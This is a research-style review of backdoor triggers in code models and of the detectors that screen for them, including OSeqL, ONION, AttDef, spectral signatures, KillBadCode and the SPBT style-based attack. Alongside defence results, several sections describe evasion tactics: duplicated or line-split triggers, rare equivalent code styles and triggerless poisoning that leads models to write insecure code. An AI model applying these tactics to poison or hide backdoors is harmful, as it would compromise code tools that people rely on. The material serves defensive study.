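| Closing brace of the `if` | 0.07 |
| Closing brace of the loop | 0.09 |
| `int capacity = 5333;` | 0.91 |
| `return total;` | 0.05 |
| Closing brace of the method | 0.62 |

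The quartiles are 0.06 and 0.12, so the upper limit is 0.21. Two lines exceed it, and removing either one changes the label. Removing the declaration changes the score more, so OSeqL reports that line. A human reviewer then checks whether the line is dead code, and confirms that it is the trigger because nothing reads `capacity`.

The test does not use line numbers, but whether it flags a line depends on the other lines in the function. Hussain and colleagues scanned two C functions that contained this same trigger. In the first, the upper limit was about 0.0015, so the trigger stood out clearly. In the second, it was 0.66, which implies that a quarter of the deletions raised the score to roughly 0.28 or more. If a verdict depends on many lines, the limit can exceed 1. With quartiles of 0.1 and 0.5, for example, it would be 1.1, and the test could not flag any line for raising the score.

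### Recall and false alarms

Hussain and colleagues tested OSeqL on defect detection in C and clone detection in Java. They poisoned 2% to 5% of the training data with one-line dead-code triggers, such as unused declarations and assertions that are always true. About half of each test set was clean, and the rest consisted only of inputs where adding the trigger had changed the model's prediction.

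The table shows the results with the quartile test, after discarding reports of a lone curly brace. The other two outlier tests performed about equally well.

| Task and model | Triggered inputs flagged (%) | Clean inputs flagged (%) | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects, CodeBERT | 99.8 | 27.2 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Defects, CodeT5 | 91.3 | 25.7 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Defects, PLBART | 98.8 | 43.2 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
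| Defects, RoBERTa | 99.2 | 46.5 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Defects, BART | 94.2 | 31.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Clones, CodeBERT | 100 | 86.4 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Clones, CodeT5 | 100 | 77.4 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Clones, PLBART | 100 | 63.2 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Clones, BART | 100 | 94.0 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

RoBERTa is missing from the clone results because its backdoor worked on only 0.28% of inputs.

The F1 scores are less impressive than they look. On a test set that is half clean, a detector that flagged every input would have a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. OSeqL's F1 scores for clone detection are only slightly higher than 0.67.

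In practice, triggers would be much rarer than in these test sets. If one function in a thousand contained a trigger, even the CodeBERT defect scan would raise about 270 false alarms for each real one. A reviewer would have to check each alarm, but could dismiss many quickly because the program plainly uses the flagged line, so it isn't dead code.

In the C functions, 39% of the false alarms pointed to a single brace, usually a closing one. Deleting a brace breaks the syntax, which can change the model's prediction for reasons unrelated to a trigger. Ignoring braces raised the average F1 on defect detection from 74% to 81.9%.

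The high recall suggests that OSeqL can find triggers in many places, but its tables do not report results by line. The test also included only inputs whose triggers succeeded, which could hide an effect of position. If a trigger often failed inside loops, the functions where it failed would be missing from the test.

### ONION and AttDef

Two detectors for ordinary text work on single words or tokens and use different scores. ONION, which Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, introduced, looks for words that seem out of place. It uses a separate language model to compute perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is. The suspicion score of word $i$ is

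$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

where $p_0$ is the perplexity of the full text and $p_i$ is the perplexity without that word. ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the remaining text to the suspect model. The score therefore contains no information about whether a word affects the suspect model's verdict.

On film reviews with single-word triggers, ONION removed about three quarters of the trigger words. The attack succeeded every time the trigger word remained, and 18% of the time when ONION had deleted it. ONION also deleted an average of 0.57 other words, mostly rare ones, from each triggered review.

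*Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents AttDef, which looks for influential tokens instead. A separate model first checks whether any token looks like a replacement. If none does, AttDef skips the remaining steps. Otherwise, it traces the suspect model's output back through the network to calculate how much each token contributed, masks the tokens that contributed most, and runs the suspect model again.

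Tracing the output back to the input tokens, as AttDef does, takes one forward and one backward pass regardless of the number of tokens. ONION needs a separate language-model run for each word. On film reviews averaging 228 words, AttDef took 0.47 seconds per review and ONION took 1.98. OSeqL needs one run per line, which took about 3.5 seconds for a 55-line defect sample and 6 seconds for a 68-line clone sample. These times come from different experiments, so they are better evidence of why each method takes time than of which is fastest.

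ONION was also less effective on long inputs. On those film reviews, it lowered attack success by an average of only 0.14 percentage points, because deleting one word barely changes the perplexity of a long text. Long functions might cause the same problem.

Sun and colleagues included both methods in their evaluation of EliBadCode. The table gives their results for CodePoisoner, whose trigger replaced the function's name with `testo_init`. The last three columns show performance on ordinary code, measured as accuracy for defect detection and F1 for clone detection. All figures are percentages.

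| Task and model | ASR, no defence | ASR, ONION | ASR, AttDef | Ordinary code, no defence | Ordinary code, ONION | Ordinary code, AttDef |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects, CodeBERT | 100 | 90.00 | 17.98 | 63.07 | 62.57 | 57.62 |
| Defects, CodeT5 | 98.64 | 87.02 | 18.64 | 64.06 | 63.96 | 56.37 |
| Clones, CodeBERT | 100 | 78.79 | 60.23 | 93.37 | 93.55 | 90.67 |
| Clones, CodeT5 | 100 | 79.09 | 61.77 | 94.58 | 93.73 | 89.44 |

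ONION left most of the backdoor intact, probably because `testo_init` looks like a name a programmer might choose. On UniXcoder, the attack still succeeded 86.43% of the time on defect detection. In a test by Li and colleagues, who designed CodePoisoner, people rated the naturalness of programs with renamed identifiers at 0.836 and clean programs at 0.852. Sun and colleagues describe their version of ONION as a defence applied before training, so its figures may come from cleaning the training data instead of the inputs.

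AttDef stopped most of the attacks on defect detection, but it also lowered CodeBERT's accuracy from 63.07% to 57.62%. Random guessing would be right half the time, so CodeBERT lost about two fifths of its advantage over guessing. The tokens that most influence a defect detector include real evidence of defects, and AttDef apparently masks some of that evidence along with the triggers.

The comparison omits OSeqL and uses a renamed function as the trigger instead of an inserted line, so it can't show which of the three methods works best on code.

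### How the trigger is laid out

The success of a method that removes one piece at a time depends less on whether the trigger is at the top or bottom of the input than on how the trigger is split among the pieces.

An attacker could defeat a line-by-line scan by inserting the same trigger twice, without retraining the model. In `countAbove`, `int capacity = 5333;` can go at both I4 and I5, because the scope of the first copy ends with the `if` block. Deleting either copy leaves the other in place, so the model's prediction would probably not change and OSeqL would report no trigger.

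A trigger that needs two separate parts to work is easier to find because deleting either part disables it, which gives the scan two chances.

Results on text suggest that repeated triggers can also weaken AttDef. On a dataset of offensive tweets, it reduced attack success by 61 percentage points when each tweet contained one trigger word, but by only 24 points when each contained three. ONION reduced it by 69 points with one trigger word and 64 with three. Li, Wu and colleagues attribute AttDef's smaller reduction mainly to unreliable scores for rare words. They also consider whether several triggers share responsibility for the output, which would lower each one's score, but AttDef worked well against several triggers in news articles and film reviews.

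Renaming a variable to a trigger puts a copy of the trigger everywhere the variable appears. If `total` becomes `testo_init`, the trigger appears on three lines, and deleting any one of them leaves at least two copies. A scan could remove every copy by replacing all occurrences of a name at once, as EliBadCode does when it measures masking sensitivity. `countAbove` has five names, so this would take only five extra runs.

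A trigger can also span more than one unit. OSeqL splits code at line breaks, which attackers can put almost anywhere. They could write `int capacity` on one line and `= 5333;` on the next, so that deleting one line would leave half of the trigger and a syntax error. Using a parser to remove complete statements would solve this problem. Token-level scans have a similar problem with `testo_init`, which a tokenizer may split into several pieces.

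Qi and colleagues tested ONION against a trigger that was a whole inserted sentence. In attacks on a BERT model, ONION reduced the success rate by 24 points on film reviews, compared with 62 points when the trigger was a single rare word. On news articles, it reduced the sentence trigger's success rate by 63 points.

Removing larger pieces requires more runs. Testing every pair of neighbouring lines would roughly double the number. Testing every possible pair in a 55-line function would take 1,485 runs, or about a minute and a half at OSeqL's speed, and would still miss a trigger inserted three times.

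Ordinary lines can also matter more than the trigger. On CodeT5, OSeqL identified the wrong line, usually a brace, in 12 of its 408 reports on triggered functions. More generally, *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* points out that a pattern that looks suspicious in one context may be legitimate in another. Chen and colleagues describe the same difficulty with natural backdoors, whose strings may be hard to distinguish from legitimate features of code.

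### Masking without changing the length

Deleting a line shifts all the code after it, just as inserting one does, so deleting a line near the top of a function shifts the most tokens. If the function is longer than the model's input limit, the deletion also brings in tokens that had been cut off.

*Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* avoids these side effects by replacing an inserted statement with an equal number of mask tokens. The paper presents an attack, not a detector. It helps an attacker choose which training examples to poison by measuring how much the trigger affects a scoring model:

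$$\left|\,\log p(y^*\mid x^{trig}) - \log p(y^*\mid x^{neut})\,\right|$$

Here $x^{trig}$ is the program with the trigger, $x^{neut}$ is the same program with the trigger masked, and $y^*$ is the attacker's target label. If the trigger is a renamed identifier, the method replaces it with an ordinary name, because a mask would disrupt the syntax.

Mask tokens can themselves change a model's output, so the paper includes two controls for the dead-code triggers. Masking the trigger changed the output 12.6 to 51.8 times as much as masking a random stretch of code of the same length. It also changed the poisoned model's output 14.9 to 24.7 times as much as that of a model trained the same way without poisoned data. Most of the measured change therefore came from the backdoor.

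The paper also compares the triggered program with the original clean program, which is equivalent to deleting the trigger. For one dead-code trigger, the resulting attack succeeded 83.72% of the time, compared with 93.52% using masks. The paper attributes the difference to the change in length. However, the deletion results varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 10.75 points), so chance could explain much of the gap.

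All the dead-code triggers in this experiment came just after the method's opening brace, where deletion moves the most code. The benefit of masking could be smaller for triggers near the end of a function.

AttDef uses masks because of the model's position vectors, while OSeqL deletes lines. Masking might prevent some of OSeqL's false alarms, but probably not those caused by braces, since masking a brace also leaves the code unbalanced. Comparing each line with random stretches of the same length could also help, because long lines may affect the output more just because they contain more tokens.

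### Triggers and adversarial perturbations

Removing one piece of the input at a time cannot by itself distinguish a trigger from an adversarial perturbation. In the earlier split of the score, $g$ was a string's average effect and $h$ depended on the particular program and site, and deleting the string removes both. An unused declaration found by DAMP could therefore pass every step of OSeqL as a trigger, because removing it restores the right answer and the reviewer would confirm that it is dead code. Deleting the line fixes that input in either case, but only a trigger means that someone has tampered with the model.

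A newer detector does not make this distinction either. In *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models*, Ghannoum and Ghafari (2025) trained a classifier called CodeGarrison on the internal vectors that other models compute for a program. It identified altered programs with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 89.3% to 91.1% for ONION on the same four attacks. The paper calls the altered programs poisoned, but the attacks (DAMP, MHM, ALERT and an adapted text attack) all search for edits that mislead an already trained model. CodeGarrison's accuracy on the adapted attack fell to 60.9% when its training data did not include that attack.

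Inserting a suspect piece into other inputs gives more information than removing it. CodeDetector, Li and colleagues' tool for screening training data, inserts each influential word into all the test programs and measures how far the model's accuracy falls. *WeDef* (2022) describes a similar test for text that inserts a word into 100 harmless samples and treats it as a trigger if more than 90% of them change label. Both tests mainly measure $g$, because a favourable $h$ in one input has little effect on the average.

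These tests move the word only to other inputs. A literature search found no detector that moves it to other sites in the same program, although one may exist. Adding this test to OSeqL would take little extra computation. After the scan flags `int capacity = 5333;` at I5, the defender could delete it, insert it at I1 to I4 in turn and run the model four more times. If declarations behave like the names in Sun and colleagues' single-function experiment, a trigger should work at every site and a perturbation only at some.

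Two text defences test robustness without locating the trigger. *RAP* (2021) adds a specially constructed word to the input and uses the difference in how robust poisoned and clean samples are to it. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) uses the difference in how sensitive poisoned and clean samples are to random masking. Both are designed to separate triggered inputs from clean ones, so their success does not show that they could separate triggers from adversarial perturbations.

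Moving the suspect line would not conclusively distinguish a trigger from an adversarial perturbation either. If the model had learned to respond to a trigger only at the top of a function, the trigger would look like a perturbation. The adversarial names that worked in most functions on two vulnerability detectors suggest that a perturbation optimized over many programs could look like a trigger. Running the same input on a trusted model might not help, because adversarial edits, like triggers, often fail on other models.

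## Screening training data, and triggers with no inserted location

Scanners such as OSeqL check one program at a time after the model is trained. A team that trains its own model can act earlier by removing poisoned examples from the training data. Because it discards whole examples, it only needs to identify which ones are poisoned. Two of the main screening methods, spectral signatures and activation clustering, do not locate the trigger. A third, KillBadCode, must identify the trigger's tokens but not their position in the program.

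### Spectral signatures

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi adapted spectral signatures from image classification. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and takes one of its internal vectors, $R(x_i)$, for each example. If the model has learned to rely on a trigger, the vectors of the poisoned examples should be shifted in a similar way. To find the shift, the defender subtracts the average vector $\hat{R}$ from each one and computes the $k$ directions in which the results vary most. With those directions as the rows of a matrix $V$, the outlier score of an example is

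$$s(x_i) = \lVert (R(x_i) - \hat{R})\,V^T \rVert_2$$

The defender deletes the examples with the highest scores, usually 1.5 times the suspected number of poisoned ones, and retrains the model. The image version used a single direction, but Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi used ten because a piece of dead code can affect a representation in more than one way.

The formula contains no line or token number, but position could still matter indirectly. A trigger that appears in many places might shift the vectors in more varied ways, which would make the poisoned examples harder to separate. The fixed trigger was always at the top of the method in these experiments, so they can't show whether this happens.

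The table gives results as percentages for Java method naming, with `create entry` as the attack's target name. For each model, it uses the internal vectors that generally worked better.

| Model | Trigger | Poisoning rate | Poisoned examples removed | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Fixed | 1 | 99.6 | 0 |
| LSTM | Grammatical | 1 | 3.9 | 97.6 |
| LSTM | Grammatical | 5 | 99.9 | 0 |
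| code2seq | Fixed | 1 | 64.5 | 88.6 |
| code2seq | Fixed | 5 | 96.9 | 2.2 |
| code2seq | Grammatical | 5 | 96.0 | 31.6 |

Screening has to remove almost all the poisoned examples. Discarding nearly two thirds of them barely weakened one backdoor, and in the last row the attack still succeeded almost a third of the time with only 4% of them left. The results also depend heavily on which vectors are used. For code2seq with the fixed trigger at 5%, the vectors from its attention step exposed 96.9% of the poisoned examples, compared with 17.6% for a plain average of its path encodings.

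### Activation clustering, and the failure on code search

Activation clustering also starts from a model trained on the suspect data. As Improta (2025) explains in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, the defender records the last hidden layer's activations for each example, reduces their dimensions and splits them into two groups, often with k-means. The idea is that the model uses different neurons to produce its output for triggered examples than for clean ones. If one group is suspiciously small, the defender treats it as poisoned.

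Neither activation clustering nor spectral signatures worked on code search. Sun and colleagues tested both on CodeBERT and CodeT5 against BadCode and the older logging-code attack, using two target words. Activation clustering flagged 3.8% to 32.8% of the poisoned snippets, and spectral signatures flagged 5.3% to 8.5%.

In all 16 tests, activation clustering flagged a larger share of the clean snippets than of the poisoned ones. Spectral signatures flagged 7% to 10% of the clean snippets, about the same as its recall, so it worked about as well as choosing snippets at random.

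A fixed location did not help the detectors much either. For the word "file" on CodeBERT, spectral signatures caught 7.84% of the snippets with logging code at the top and 5.25% of those with BadCode's suffix, which is added to either the function name or a rare variable.

*MT4DP* (2025), which presents a detector for poisoned code-search data, attributes the failure of such outlier methods partly to differences between poisoning in search and in classification. In the method-naming attack, every poisoned example had the same output, which encouraged the model to give them similar vectors. Poisoned search snippets keep their own descriptions and share only the target word, which may leave a much weaker signature.

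### Tuning spectral signatures for code

Most later studies kept Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's settings. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, asked whether other settings would do better. They tried 28 combinations:

- seven values of $k$ from 1 to 50
- vectors from CodeBERT or CodeT5
- removal of 10% or 15% of the data

They tested each combination on Python code summarization against fixed dead code, grammatical dead code and AFRAIDOOR, at three poisoning rates. The table shows how often, in percent, the attack still produced its target sentence after the defence. The usual settings are $k=10$ and removing a share of the training data equal to 1.5 times the poisoning rate.

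| Attack | Poisoning rate | Usual settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5 | 98.25 | 28.07 |
| Fixed | 10 | 100 | 42.11 |
| Grammatical | 5 | 100 | 4.29 |
| Grammatical | 10 | 100 | 99.02 |
| AFRAIDOOR | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| AFRAIDOOR | 10 | 38.95 | 13.68 |

At a 1% poisoning rate, both settings reduced every attack's success rate to zero. Le and colleagues report an average gain of 41.67 percentage points over the six scenarios in which they judged the usual settings suboptimal. However, the success rate differs in only five of the nine scenarios, and the average gain over all nine is about 28 points.

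They advise using many directions when poisoning is rare and few when it is common. The evidence for using many when poisoning is rare is strong. At 1% poisoning, attacks succeeded 10.8% of the time on average with ten or more directions and 97.8% of the time with fewer. At 5% and 10% poisoning, using few directions helped by only 6.4 and 1.5 points, well within the margins of error.

The results with the best settings are a best case, because the researchers chose those settings after measuring the attacks. A real defender doesn't know the poisoning rate. Le and colleagues suggest estimating it from the model's test score, which rises noticeably if the test data come from the same heavily poisoned source. Removing a fixed 10% of the data also throws away clean examples, which make up at least nine in ten of those removed if only 1% of the data is poisoned.

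Retraining a model for every setting is expensive, so researchers often compare settings by recall. Le and colleagues found that recall correlated only weakly with the actual reduction in attack success (0.31), while the share of the remaining data that is clean did much better (0.76). They call this share the negative predictive value (NPV). If $\epsilon$ is the poisoning rate, $r$ the share of the data removed and $\rho$ the recall, then

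$$NPV = 1 - \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\rho)}{1-r}$$

When the poisoning rate $\epsilon$ and removal share $r$ are fixed, NPV and recall rank settings in the same order. NPV therefore has an advantage only when one of these varies, because it reflects how much poison is left. Computing NPV requires knowing which examples are poisoned, so researchers can use it but a defender with unlabelled data cannot.

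Tuning helped less on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, at 1% poisoning. Raising $k$ from 10 to 50 cut the success rate of AFRAIDOOR from 25% to 12.5% and of grammatical dead code from 100% to 50%. Fixed dead code still succeeded every time, although more than 99.9% of the remaining data was clean. These success rates are all multiples of 12.5%, so they may come from very few test programs.

### KillBadCode: rare tokens, wherever they occur

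KillBadCode doesn't need a poisoned model. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, based it on the same observation as ONION, that a trigger makes text less natural. They train a simple model on about 2,000 clean snippets to predict each token from the three before it. KillBadCode then deletes one token at a time from every suspect snippet and adds up the improvements for each distinct token $t$:

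$$\Delta(t) = \sum_{s}\;\sum_{i:\,s_i=t} \max\big(0,\; H(s)-H(s_{-i})\big)$$

Here $H(s)$ is the cross-entropy of snippet $s$, a measure of how badly the model predicts it, and $s_{-i}$ is the snippet without its $i$-th token. KillBadCode treats the ten tokens with the highest totals as triggers and discards every example that contains one.

ONION checks each text separately, which leads to many false alarms on code. In one snippet, deleting the ordinary token `hex` improved naturalness more than deleting BadCode's trigger `rb`. When the improvements were added up over the whole dataset, however, the total for `rb` was far larger. This total includes every place where a token occurs, so the attacker gains little by moving the trigger around.

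KillBadCode found all the poisoned examples in 20 tests, which covered five triggers and four tasks. Its false positive rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.4% and was highest for CodePoisoner's renaming, probably because the tokenizer splits the new name into fragments that also appear in ordinary code. Replacing CodeLlama's tokenizer with CodeBERT's reduced average recall on defect detection from 100% to 8.4%.

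Even a low false positive rate means discarding a lot of clean code. For BadCode on defect detection, the rate was 3.81% with 1% of the data poisoned, so KillBadCode removed almost four clean functions for each poisoned one. The paper reports 96% precision for this test, which doesn't fit those figures. Losing this clean code did little harm. Across the five triggers, the defect-detection model's accuracy stayed about the same and attack success fell from 99% to 34%, close to the 31% measured on an unpoisoned model.

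An attacker who knows about KillBadCode can try to evade it by choosing where to put the trigger. In one test, the attacker tried five trigger tokens on different variables and kept the most natural combination. KillBadCode's recall fell only to between 94% and 97%, depending on the task. A common token such as `get`, which appears in 61% of the Python snippets, keeps the code natural but makes a poor backdoor.

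### A trigger made by rewriting ordinary code

KillBadCode relies on the attacker adding something unusual. SPBT, the attack in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, instead rewrites an ordinary construct into a rare but equivalent form.

Suppose that `countAbove` used an index for its loop:

```java
for (int i = 0; i < values.length; i++) {
    if (values[i] > limit) {
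        total = total + 1;
    }
}
```

One of SPBT's triggers takes the three parts out of the loop's header:

```java
int i = 0;
for (;;) {
    if (i >= values.length) break;
    if (values[i] > limit) {
        total = total + 1;
    }
    i++;
}
```

Both versions do the same thing. The trigger is the arrangement of the code, which extends from before the loop to its last line, and removing any part of it would break the program. The attacker can't move the trigger elsewhere, because it has to go where the function has a loop, and a function without loops can't contain it.

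The attack's list of 25 such patterns includes naming styles, ways of declaring variables and ways of adding one to a counter. The attacker looks for patterns that occur in fewer than 10% of programs in a large public collection. The loop above appears in 1.71% of the C examples, compared with 27.92% for the usual form. The attacker then trains briefly on each candidate and favours those for which the loss on poisoned examples falls fastest. This early fall correlated strongly with eventual attack success (0.79 for defect detection and 0.84 for clone detection).

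In each poisoned example, the attack rewrites every construct of the chosen type. The table gives success rates on CodeBERT, measured as the percentage of triggered test programs for which the model produced the attacker's intended output. The last column shows inserted dead code for comparison.

| Task | SPBT, 1% poisoned | SPBT, 5% | SPBT, 10% | Dead code, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 93.72 | 98.86 | 99.45 | 100 |
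| Defect detection | 70.46 | 93.17 | 95.50 | 99.78 |
| Translation, Java to C# | 78.31 | 96.24 | 97.17 | 90.63 |
| Code repair | 97.65 | 99.68 | 98.68 | 100 |

In code summarization, the fifth task, SPBT succeeded 90% to 99% of the time across four languages with 10% of the data poisoned. At the same poisoning rate, it succeeded 93% to 98% of the time against StarCoder, a model with 3 billion parameters, on the four tasks in the table. A rare style therefore works nearly as well as inserted code when enough examples are poisoned, but is generally weaker when few are.

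The figures for single patterns are less reliable. The paper reports four success rates from different experiments for the loop trigger on the CodeBERT defect detector at 1% poisoning, ranging from 58.56% to 86.32%. Differences of ten or twenty points between patterns may therefore mean little.

### How often detectors noticed it

The researchers tested spectral signatures, activation clustering and two newer detectors, BadActs and DAN, which also look for unusual internal activations. Each cell gives the percentage of poisoned examples flagged, then the percentage of clean examples flagged. The poisoning rate was 10%.

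| Model and trigger | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | BadActs | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5, dead code | 40.0 / 26.3 | 43.6 / 4.4 | 51.6 / 4.7 | 73.2 / 4.4 |
| CodeT5, SPBT | 16.1 / 23.2 | 19.5 / 4.1 | 16.9 / 3.9 | 21.1 / 3.7 |
| StarCoder, dead code | 100 / 0 | 23.2 / 3.6 | 62.4 / 4.8 | 62.4 / 4.7 |
| StarCoder, SPBT | 48.4 / 26.5 | 30.3 / 3.3 | 2.4 / 4.7 | 3.5 / 4.6 |

Averaged over the four detectors, recall for SPBT was 18% on CodeT5 and 21% on StarCoder, compared with 52% to 66% for dead code, altered names and AFRAIDOOR. On StarCoder, BadActs and DAN flagged SPBT's examples less often than clean ones. Spectral signatures, however, caught more of SPBT's examples on StarCoder than of those with dead code. None of these detectors works by locating a trigger, so location can't be the direct reason that SPBT evades them. According to the paper, SPBT evades them because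 a rare style resembles the natural variety of clean code.

People also found the rewritten code hard to spot. Two groups of ten reviewers had F1 scores of 0.39 and 0.48 for SPBT, compared with 0.84 and 0.92 for dead code. If a quarter of the examples were poisoned, as reported in the study, flagging every example would have scored 0.40.

### Searching for a foreign piece

The study did not test OSeqL, EliBadCode or KillBadCode, but their designs suggest that all three could miss the rewritten loop. OSeqL's line-by-line scan could delete `i++;` and still leave most of the pattern in place. If the deletion did change the model's output, OSeqL's reviewer would find that the program needs the line and would probably dismiss the alarm. EliBadCode searches for strings made of identifier tokens, and this trigger contains none. KillBadCode would find only common tokens such as `for` and `break`.

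Triggers based on naming style are easier to defend against. Starting identifiers with an underscore was the strongest single style for attacking defect detection, with a success rate of 97% when 1% of the training data was poisoned. Giving every identifier a neutral name would remove this trigger wherever the names occur.

SPBT also makes position sensitivity harder to define. Because the attack always rewrites every matching construct, the results don't show whether rewriting one loop would be enough, or whether the loop's position in the function matters. To test this, a researcher could take functions with two loops of similar length, rewrite only the first or only the second, and compare the results.

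### Normalizing code style

Converting all code to one style before training should remove a stylistic trigger if the defender chooses the right construct. The researchers tested this against the loop trigger with 5% of the data poisoned. Imposing a different form of `for` header reduced the attack's success rate from 89.09% to 7.15%, but imposing `while` loops left it at 88.95%. This may be because `while (true)` would keep the `break` and the displaced increment, so the model could still recognize the arrangement.

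Imposing the trigger's own style reportedly raised success to 99.23%. This is hard to reconcile with the same paper's finding that success fell below 50% on average once 60% of the clean examples contained the trigger. If every loop in the training data has the same form, a model cannot use that form to predict the label. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

An attacker can also combine two styles, so that normalizing one leaves the other. In one model, a trigger combining the rare loop with the increment `i = i + 1` succeeded 82.65% of the time, averaged over three poisoning rates. The loop alone still succeeded 80.82% of the time, but the increment alone only 32.04%, so a defender would have to normalize the style that the model relies on most, in this case the loop.

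Language models can rewrite code to disrupt triggers without being told which style to target. The researchers gave ten models from 2024 and early 2025 100 poisoned examples of each attack. On average, rewriting disrupted 63% of SPBT's triggers and 97% of inserted ones. Against SPBT, Llama3-70B disrupted the most triggers (77%) and Qwen2.5-14B the fewest (48%), although the paper's text describes Qwen2.5-14B as the most effective. Current models may do better, but the researchers consider this approach too expensive for datasets with millions of examples. They recommend cheaper rule-based normalizers, records of who submitted each piece of code, training that makes models ignore style, and statistics on how often each style normally occurs.

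### Counting patterns across a dataset

*DeCoMa* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) already uses statistics of this kind to find and remove watermarks in code datasets. Some dataset owners hide these watermarks in their code so that they can later prove that someone trained a model on it. *CodeMark* (Sun, 2023) makes them from semantics-preserving edits.

DeCoMa parses each program and replaces specific names, numbers and strings with placeholders, so `print(x, flush=True)` and `print(total, flush=True)` become the same template, whatever line they are on. It then looks for pairs of templates that occur together unusually often, ignores pairs that are also common in a few clean samples, and deletes any example that contains a remaining pair. It found every marked example in 14 tests, some of which used triggers from BadCode and AFRAIDOOR. For one watermark, spectral signatures and activation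 clustering could not separate the marked examples from clean code.

DeCoMa's templates cover comments, identifiers and single expressions, but SPBT's loop trigger spans several statements. DeCoMa's tests also covered only completion, summarization and search, where the output is text or code that can form half of a pair. To catch SPBT in a defect dataset, a defender would need to count loop styles and compare them with the labels, which neither paper tested.

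Counting works only if the poisoned examples share a pattern. *Train in Vain* (2026) varies both the templates and the contexts where they are inserted, to make a dataset less useful to anyone who trains on it without permission. A CodeBERT classifier trained on 100,000 examples, half of them poisoned, had no threshold that caught the poisoned code without also flagging clean code.

Improta tested poisoning with no trigger. The attacker leaves the description of a programming task unchanged and replaces its secure solution with a vulnerable one, so that the model learns to write insecure code for similar requests. Spectral signatures and activation clustering failed to isolate the poisoned examples. Static analysis, which looks for the vulnerability instead of a trigger, missed some of them and raised false alarms on clean code.
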